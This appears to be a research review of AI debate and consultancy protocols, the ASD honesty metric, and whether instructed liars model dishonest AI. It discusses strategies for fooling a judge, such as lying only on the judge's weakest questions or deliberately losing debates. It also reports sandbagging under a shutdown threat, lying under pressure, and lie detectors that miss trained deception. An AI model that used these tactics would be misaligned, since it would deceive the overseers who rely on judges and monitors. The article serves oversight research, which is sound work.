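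Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore calculated their results with the *Brier score*, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. For two possible answers, it is the sum of the squared errors in their probabilities. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% for each answer scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The researchers put a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.

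The Brier version of ASD, as printed, simplifies to:

ASD = 2 × (*p*_true − *p*_false)

When the agent defends right and wrong answers equally often, the judge's average probability for the right answer follows the earlier formula for judge accuracy, with these probabilities in place of *a* and *b*:

½ + ½ × (*p*_true − *p*_false)

Both expressions depend only on *p*_true − *p*_false, so they always rank protocols in the same order. The Brier version of ASD is four times the distance between this average and 50%. It avoids the problem with OpenTrust, but so does ordinary consultancy with equal assignment, for the same reason.

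The logarithmic version can rank protocols differently. Take a sceptical judge, who gives defended right answers 30% and defended wrong answers 10%, and a trusting judge, who gives them 90% and 70%. Either judge's average probability for the right answer is 60%. The calculation comes out as follows:

| How the judge's probability becomes a reward | Sceptical judge (30% and 10%) | Trusting judge (90% and 70%) |
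|---|---|---|
| Printed Brier version | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| Log odds | 1.35 | 1.35 |

If convincingness is measured as the logarithm of the judge's confidence, arguing for the truth triples the sceptical judge's confidence but raises the trusting judge's by less than a third. An agent at temperature 1 would then defend the truth 75% of the time before the sceptical judge and 56% of the time before the trusting one. On the log-odds scale, which Roger considers natural for convincingness, the truth again has the same advantage with both judges.

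ASD is meant to predict how training would change an agent, so it should use the reward the agent would be trained on. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on the judge's confidence, which corresponds to the first row. Radhakrishnan's reward for Claude 2 was a difference between logits, which corresponds to the last row. A high logarithmic ASD would be weak evidence of how training would change the agents in either experiment.

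There is some doubt about how the Brier score was applied in consultancy. In debate, where the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to 100%, the simplification above holds however one writes the formula. In consultancy, they needn't add up to 100%. If the agent's score were just the negative Brier score, −2 × (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the defended answer, ASD would be:

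2 × (*p*_true − *p*_false) × (2 − *p*_true − *p*_false)

The sceptical judge would then score 0.64 and the trusting one 0.16, so this version could also rank protocols differently from accuracy. The paper's pseudocode for the individual protocols ends with the judge's probability, before any scoring, so it doesn't show which version of the score the paper uses.

### A library for comparing protocols

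Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published SOlib, a Python package that separates the agent from the protocol, so that other researchers could test new protocols in the same way.

An agent is a function that takes the conversation so far and an answer to defend, called the `answer_case`, and returns text. The `answer_case` represents the agent's "alignment". The same model is aligned when its prompt gives it the right answer to defend and misaligned when its prompt gives it the wrong one.

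A protocol sets who speaks when and what the judge reads, and it returns the judge's probability. The library runs the protocol once for each answer and computes the scores, so a researcher testing a new idea only has to write the protocol. The framework could also extend beyond right and wrong answers to tasks where each possible output has a value, such as a quality rating.

### The experiment with GPT-4o-mini

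The researchers demonstrated the library on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each tested with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with basic prompting and no special training.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers by brainstorming mistakes, drafting at least three wrong solutions, rating their plausibility and submitting the best. Its instructions were to make conceptual mistakes, such as confusing "more" with "less", because agents with calculators would be unlikely to get simple arithmetic wrong. Claude also had to remove any stylistic clues that might reveal the solution was wrong. This gave the dishonest agent a more convincing answer than a randomly chosen wrong option would have.

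Besides debate and consultancy, the researchers tested a protocol they call *propaganda*, which imitates RLHF. The judge reads an argument for one answer and can't ask questions. They also tested the judge alone. The agent's score then depends on how much the judge already agrees with it, which imitates supervised learning.

The third column below uses the simplified formula to convert ASD into the judge's average probability for the right answer. The last column is the *expected judge score*, the negative Brier score the judge's forecasts would receive if the agent chose sides by the softmax rule at temperature 1.

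| Protocol | ASD | Average probability for the right answer (calculated) | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% | −0.158 to −0.142 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | 81% | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% | −0.629 to −0.545 |

Debate gave the agent the strongest incentive to tell the truth, but in the third column it leads the unaided judge by only three to five percentage points. An average over 100 questions can have a standard error of about four points. Using the same questions for every protocol makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but the researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. OpenTrust's score of over 90% would have been the highest in the column.

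The unaided judge was also at a disadvantage because its prompt asked only for the symbol of the chosen option, leaving it no room to work through the problem. In debate, it could read the debaters' working. Some of debate's benefit may therefore have come from having the calculation written out, which the judge could perhaps have done itself. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when they compared debate with direct question answering on tasks of this sort.

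Debates with four turns did no better than debates with two, and having the debaters write at the same time rather than take turns made no significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues caution that the theory behind debate predicts a benefit from extra turns only on problems harder than these.

### Why consultancy did so badly

A judge who always answered 50% would have an expected judge score of −0.5 on the Brier scale. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all four versions of consultancy scored worse than that.

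Propaganda and consultancy both present one side, but the judge exchanges messages with the agent only in consultancy, where the expected agent score was consistently high. The researchers conclude that interaction makes the judge, or at least GPT-4o-mini, easier to manipulate. The score was high even though the prompt for the judge's questions warned that the consultant might not be truthful.

Another possible explanation is that the agents had different prompts. In propaganda, the agent received the same prompt as a debater, which told it to argue as well as it could, look for a reading of the question that would make its answer right, and expect an opponent to argue the opposite. The consultant was told that its "sole goal" was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct. An agent that expects a rebuttal may argue more carefully than one that is allowed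 to make things up. Researchers would have to give both agents the same prompt to separate the two explanations.

The choice of judge also limits the conclusion. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and weaker models respond differently to debate, so people may not share GPT-4o-mini's weakness in conversation.

### Extrapolating to more capable agents

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also compared ASD with the expected agent score across their five agents. In debate, agents with a higher expected score had a higher ASD. The researchers say this reproduces Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers, and they see it as a hopeful sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. ASD also rose with expected score in propaganda. Consultancy showed no significant trend, with slopes between −7.2 and 6.8 in its four versions.

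In debate, part of this trend may follow from the definitions. When a model debates a copy of itself, *p*_false is 1 − *p*_true. With the logarithmic score at temperature 1, the expected agent score is then:

*p*_true × ln *p*_true + (1 − *p*_true) × ln(1 − *p*_true)

This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of the judge's belief. It rises from −0.61 to −0.33 as the judge's confidence in the truth rises from 70% to 90%, while ASD rises from 0.85 to 2.20. A debater may therefore get a high expected score just because its debates leave the judge sure of the answer. If the truth usually wins, the judge's certainty alone produces a high ASD. Elo ratings don't have this problem, since a debater earns them against other debaters.

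An informal experiment before the benchmark did use Elo ratings, also with 100 grade-school problems. It had seven debaters, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four judges. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate, and debate didn't consistently beat the unaided judge. Different models, prompts and wrong answers may partly explain why the trend appeared in the later result, but the change of measure is a simpler explanation.

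Even a well-measured trend might not continue. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and others compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between judge and agent. But in all four games, success became less likely as the agent grew stronger. *Synthetic scalable oversight* (2026) warns that tests of this kind can't reassure us about problems of superhuman size, because they have to extrapolate. Mathematical analyses of debate can cover problems of that size, but it is hard to tell whether their assumptions hold for a real question.

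### What later studies measured instead

Later experiments have mostly used other scores. Recchia and colleagues cite the proposal, but they test whether a protocol outperforms deference to the model. This standard is almost the opposite of ASD, because deference has an ASD of zero but would have given their participants 75% accuracy, more than they achieved with help. Someone who needs answers from today's models should care about beating deference, while a developer who plans to train a model on the judge's verdicts has more reason to care about ASD.

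ASD requires someone to defend both a right and a wrong answer to every question, so Elasky and colleagues couldn't have calculated it from their main experiment, where agents defended only the answers they had chosen. They used macro-F1 instead, which penalises a judge who always agrees. The judge with 60.8% accuracy had a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Macro-F1 still depends on how often the agent is right, though less than accuracy does. For the earlier judge, who accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to 83% when the agent's share of right answers goes from 50% to 88%, while macro-F1 rises only from 0.56 to 0.60.

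A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* raised a different worry, that the F1 score favours judges whose verdicts are balanced. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one saying "correct" half the time and the other 90% of the time. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40, but ASD would be zero for both. The reply was that plain accuracy would have distorted the comparison in the other direction, because the agents were right on 55% to 78% of the problems and judges in consultancy tended to agree with them.

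### Measuring the incentive by training

ASD removes the assumption about how often the agent lies, but *p*_false still comes from an agent instructed to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". If a more skilful liar raised *p*_false from 60% to 75% in the first example, ASD would fall from 0.29 to 0.06. At a temperature of 0.1, the predicted chance of honesty would fall from 95% to 66%.

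Researchers can avoid instructing an agent to lie by using Roger's stricter test, which adds a bonus ε for wrong answers and measures how large it must be before the agent lies. If the reward is otherwise the judge's confidence, an agent that maximises its reward starts lying once ε exceeds *p*_true − *p*_false, which is 0.2 in the same example. This threshold is half the printed Brier version of ASD, but it reflects the best lies the agent has learned to tell in training.

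*Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* reports an experiment along these lines, based on the party game Codenames, in which players give one-word clues to groups of words. The researchers simulated overseers with various flaws and trained a model with adversarial incentives of different strengths. The incentive needed to produce reward hacking depended on the training protocol and was stronger for the scalable oversight techniques. These techniques could also fully compensate for some of the overseers' flaws, but they used more computation.

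## Whether a simulated liar stands in for a dishonest AI system

Most results on debate and consultancy depend on how well a model lies when an experimenter tells it to. A model lying for its own ends might argue better, lie only when it expects to succeed, or lose a debate on purpose when assigned to defend the correct answer.

### Liars held back by honesty training

Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a wrong answer. On exam questions, some admitted to the subtle errors they had introduced to reach that answer, and Khan and colleagues couldn't prevent this by changing the prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo for debate, but the model couldn't produce compelling debates or follow intricate prompts.

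They expected *helpful-only* models to lie better on such questions. Developers train these models to follow instructions, but not to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. Kenton and colleagues also thought that honesty training might hamper the dishonest agent, and suggested repeating their study with helpful-only models. They point out that debate is supposed to produce honesty. If the models are already honest, a protocol can look effective because of their honesty training.

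Researchers can count the debates in which the liar concedes and exclude them. If the judge is right in 76 of 100 debates, including 10 in which the liar concedes, the judge is right in 66 of the other 90, or 73%. Half-hearted arguments are harder to correct for, because a weak argument may only mean that there was little to say for the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues' results with human debaters are somewhat reassuring. The debaters had no honesty training of this kind, and many were used to arguing for assigned positions, yet debate still beat consultancy by ten points. Training can also remove some of the handicap, as it did for OpenAI's "sneaky" prover.

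### Lying only where the judge is weak

An instructed liar can also be too strong an opponent, because it usually lies on half of the questions. A cautious deceiver would lie far less often, since it would tell the truth wherever it expected to be caught. A judge would see fewer lies from it than in the experiment, but those lies would be more likely to fool the judge.

Suppose a judge hears a consultant on 100 questions and accepts 90% of right answers. The judge accepts wrong answers 20% of the time on 90 of the questions and 90% of the time on the other ten. If an experimenter assigns wrong answers at random, the judge will accept 27% of them. The table shows the expected results for two consultants who each lie ten times.

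| | Ten lies placed at random | Ten lies on the judge's weakest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the judge accepts | 2.7 | 9 |
| Lies the judge rejects | 7.3 | 1 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 9 | 9 |
| Judge accuracy | 88% | 82% |

When the consultant chooses which questions to lie on instead of lying at random, its successful lies more than triple, but judge accuracy falls by only six points. The selective liar is also harder to identify, because a developer who investigated every answer the judge rejected would mostly find right answers. Only 10% of the rejected answers are lies, compared with 45% when the lies are random.

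Even imperfect knowledge of the judge helps the consultant. If only five of its ten lies fell on the weak questions, the judge would still accept 5.5 of the ten on average, twice as many as with random placement. The consultant could also save its lies for the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage, which these counts don't measure.

An agent also tends to make sincere errors on hard questions, but a strategic liar can choose to lie on questions that are easy for it and hard for the judge.

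Khan and colleagues' results suggest that a liar could benefit from choosing which questions to lie about and which judges to lie to. Human judges' accuracy varied much more across questions and across judges when the consultant was lying than when it was honest. It varied less in debate, so an opponent may leave a selective liar fewer easy targets. Some of this variation must be chance, because each question had only four to eight judgements per protocol.

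Researchers could measure the danger with model judges by running every lie many times. They would use half the runs to find the questions where lies succeeded most often, then measure how often the judge accepted lies on those questions in the other half. If they used the same runs for both steps, lies that succeeded by luck would inflate the result.

### A debater that loses on purpose

Debate also relies on both sides trying to win. If two copies of a model share a goal that the wrong answer would advance, the copy assigned the right answer can deliberately argue badly. The judge then hears a serious case only for the wrong answer, even though the two copies appear to disagree.

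In the worst case, this is little better than a consultancy in which the consultant always lies. The GPT-4-Turbo judge in the story experiments accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers defended by the strongest consultants. If the consultant always lied, a judge that accepted wrong answers at that rate would be right at most 20% of the time, far less often than if it guessed.

A debater's deliberate omissions might not look suspicious in a transcript. Truthful debaters in the story experiments often chose poor quotations, and Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the human judges' mistakes in debate, the truthful debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. These were probably failures of skill, but a debater that left out the decisive sentence on purpose could produce the same text.

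If researchers know the right answers, they can detect a debater that consistently loses on purpose when defending them, because its Elo rating will be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A debater that deliberately lost only a few important debates would barely change either rating. Training should discourage deliberate losing because a better argument for the same answer would earn more reward, but this works only if the model sometimes produces the better argument.

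Ordinary assigned-role experiments can't reveal a debater losing on purpose, because researchers instruct both sides to win. Researchers could add a third role, an agent that defends the right answer but tries to lose without the judge noticing. They could then test possible remedies, such as pairing debaters from different developers.

Researchers can induce models to underperform in simpler settings. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe a chess test in which the prompt gave the model a rating of 1160 and said that exceeding 1200 would lead to its shutdown and deletion. The model chose the wrong move in a mate-in-two problem and kept to it when asked to reconsider. It found the right move when the prompt described a player rated above 1800 and contained no threat. The model may have been avoiding shutdown, or it may have been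 playing like the weak player in the prompt. Every model had a lie rate above 76% across the tests of deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

### Lies told under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict their own beliefs when a situation gives them a reason to. In one example, the model plays a drug company's media relations specialist. The company has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, but the manager wants to publicly blame the recall on a packaging defect. A customer then asks about the recall.

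For questions about general facts, the researchers first establish what the model believes. They ask about the fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree and the model contradicts them under pressure, the researchers count that as a lie. They don't count evasive answers as lies.

On about 1,500 examples, Grok 2 lied 63% of the time, GPT-4o 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o about its statements in a way meant to remove the pressure, its account of whether it had lied matched their label in 83.6% of cases.

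Some of these lies are close to instructed ones. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six categories, which include requests to generate misinformation and to continue drafts that already contain falsehoods. The overall rates therefore mix lies told under pressure with lies that somebody requested.

MASK shows that models can lie on some questions and not on others without an experimenter assigning the lies, but it doesn't show that they lie where they are least likely to be caught. Its belief check would also be useful in debate experiments, where it could distinguish instructed lies from cases where the agent believes the wrong answer it was assigned.

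Among 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate about the facts (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). If this pattern holds for newer models, honesty training won't necessarily handicap instructed liars more as models become more capable.

### Instructed and uninstructed lies inside the model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In one version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the other, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

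Luikham looked for the direction in the model's internal activity that best separated deceptive answers from honest ones, and compared the directions from the two versions. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so the lies in the two versions had much in common but were far from the same.

The overlap also affected behaviour. Luikham *steered* the model by adding a direction to its internal activity while it wrote. Adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score on uninstructed prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering the other way raised the share of honest answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. Steering might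 therefore let researchers make a less inhibited liar for debate experiments without retraining a model, provided it still argued coherently.

Without an instruction, the model rarely made things up but often left things out, with average scores of 6 for fabrication and 50 for omission. Lying consultants in the story experiments also misled human judges mainly by omission. In consultancy, a liar instructed to invent facts would therefore be a poor substitute for a model that tends to leave facts out.

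The study covers only one model and has a single author. A language model wrote the scenarios and another judged which answers were deceptive.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger difference. The researchers tested a lie detector on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger one's. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. But a debate judge may well miss subtle lies too.

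### Models trained to lie

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden fault and then study it as a *model organism*. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many model organisms of deception may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to repeat it without any sense that it is false. The paper found limited evidence that models in seven families of existing model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

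They therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. In their written reasoning, these models stated beliefs that they denied in their answers. One treated the user as a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages.

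Three detectors that use internal activity or output probabilities did well on prompted lies but much worse on these trained ones. The next table shows this result alongside the two comparisons of instructed and uninstructed lies. The measures differ, but chance performance is 0.5 on all of them.

| Study | Measure | Instructed or prompted lies | Other lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham, detector trained on instructed lies | Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.89, uninstructed |
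| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | Chance that a lie scores above a truthful answer | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.53 to 0.72, uninstructed |
| Cooney and colleagues, three detectors | Median balanced accuracy | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.65, trained |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, still reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

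The drop might have come from the subject of the lies instead of the training. To check, the researchers prompted a model without the special training to produce the hidden-gender behaviour. According to their online summary of *Did you lie?*, two of the detectors failed on this version too. The third, which reads the model's activity after asking whether it lied, worked on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, so training made the lie harder for that detector to catch.

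Cooney and colleagues also describe an earlier set of tests, Liars' Bench (2025), which includes both prompted and trained lies. Two of the same types of detector performed close to chance in many of its settings. Given the doubts about what trained models believe, a low score could mean either that the detector missed a lie or that there was no lie to find.

### What this means for a judge

These detectors mostly examine the model's internals, while a judge in debate or consultancy reads arguments. An instructed lie could differ internally from a strategic one and still mislead a judge in the same way, so the detector results don't show that debate would fail against an uninstructed liar. But researchers shouldn't test a judge assisted by a lie detector on instructed lies alone, because the detector might be nearly useless against other lies.

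A judge trained with assigned answers learns from instructed lies, and what it learns may not carry over to other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie used in training, the models' score rose from 0.60 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. On other kinds it was between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than without fine-tuning. The models seem to have learned what particular settings looked like, and a trained judge could do the same.

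Results from instructed liars should carry over better to dishonest AI systems when judges rely on checkable evidence than when they react to tone or hesitation, because a passage that refutes an answer does so whether the agent was lying, mistaken or playing a part. Researchers could test this by training a judge on instructed liars and then having it judge an agent that had learned to deceive through its reward.

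Hopkins and colleagues also question role-play because a model playing a company spokesperson may represent itself as speaking for a character, or may even hold different beliefs while in the role. An instructed debater might do the same. It would then lack the knowledge that sets a strategic liar apart, but its arguments could be just as misleading.

### More persuasive agents

Better liars are less of a problem if skill at arguing helps debaters defending the correct answer at least as much as those defending a wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend. Neither study included a model newer than 2024.

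Models have since become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Their AI persuaders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On British policy questions, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. When limited to about 50 words per message and a human writing speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

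The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the two apart, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These conversations had no opposing persuader, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer. The study therefore can't show whether the truth keeps its advantage in debate, or whether AI persuades people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. But it suggests that an adviser without an opponent can gain from false claims that nobody checks. The story experiments limited this risk by verifying quotations and restricting the length of arguments. A consultant without those limits might be more persuasive than the ones in the experiments.

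### Why researchers still use instructed liars

Lies are hard to label when the model wasn't instructed to tell them. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled such lies from changes in the model's answers, and about 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 checked them. Ren and colleagues compared their automated labels with their own judgement on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. An experimenter who assigns a wrong answer from a good question set knows that the answer is wrong, even if it is unclear what the agent believes.

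Uninstructed lies may also be rare. If an agent lies on 2% of questions, researchers need about 5,000 questions to collect 100 lies. If they assign the answers, they need only 100 questions, and they can run each one again with the right answer assigned to get equal numbers of lies and truths.

Assigning positions also keeps the lies the same in debate and consultancy, and other researchers can repeat the comparison with a newer model or a different judge.

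When a model told to lie fools the judge, the result is a useful warning even if the model argues badly, because a strategic liar could use the same arguments. A failure to fool the judge is less informative, since a model without honesty training might have succeeded.

Researchers could keep most of these advantages and still study selective lying. They could show an agent 100 questions with both answers, describe the judge, and require the agent to lie on ten questions of its choice. They would still know every label and control the number of lies. Comparing this with a second run, in which the ten lies are assigned at random, would show how much the agent gained by choosing where to lie.
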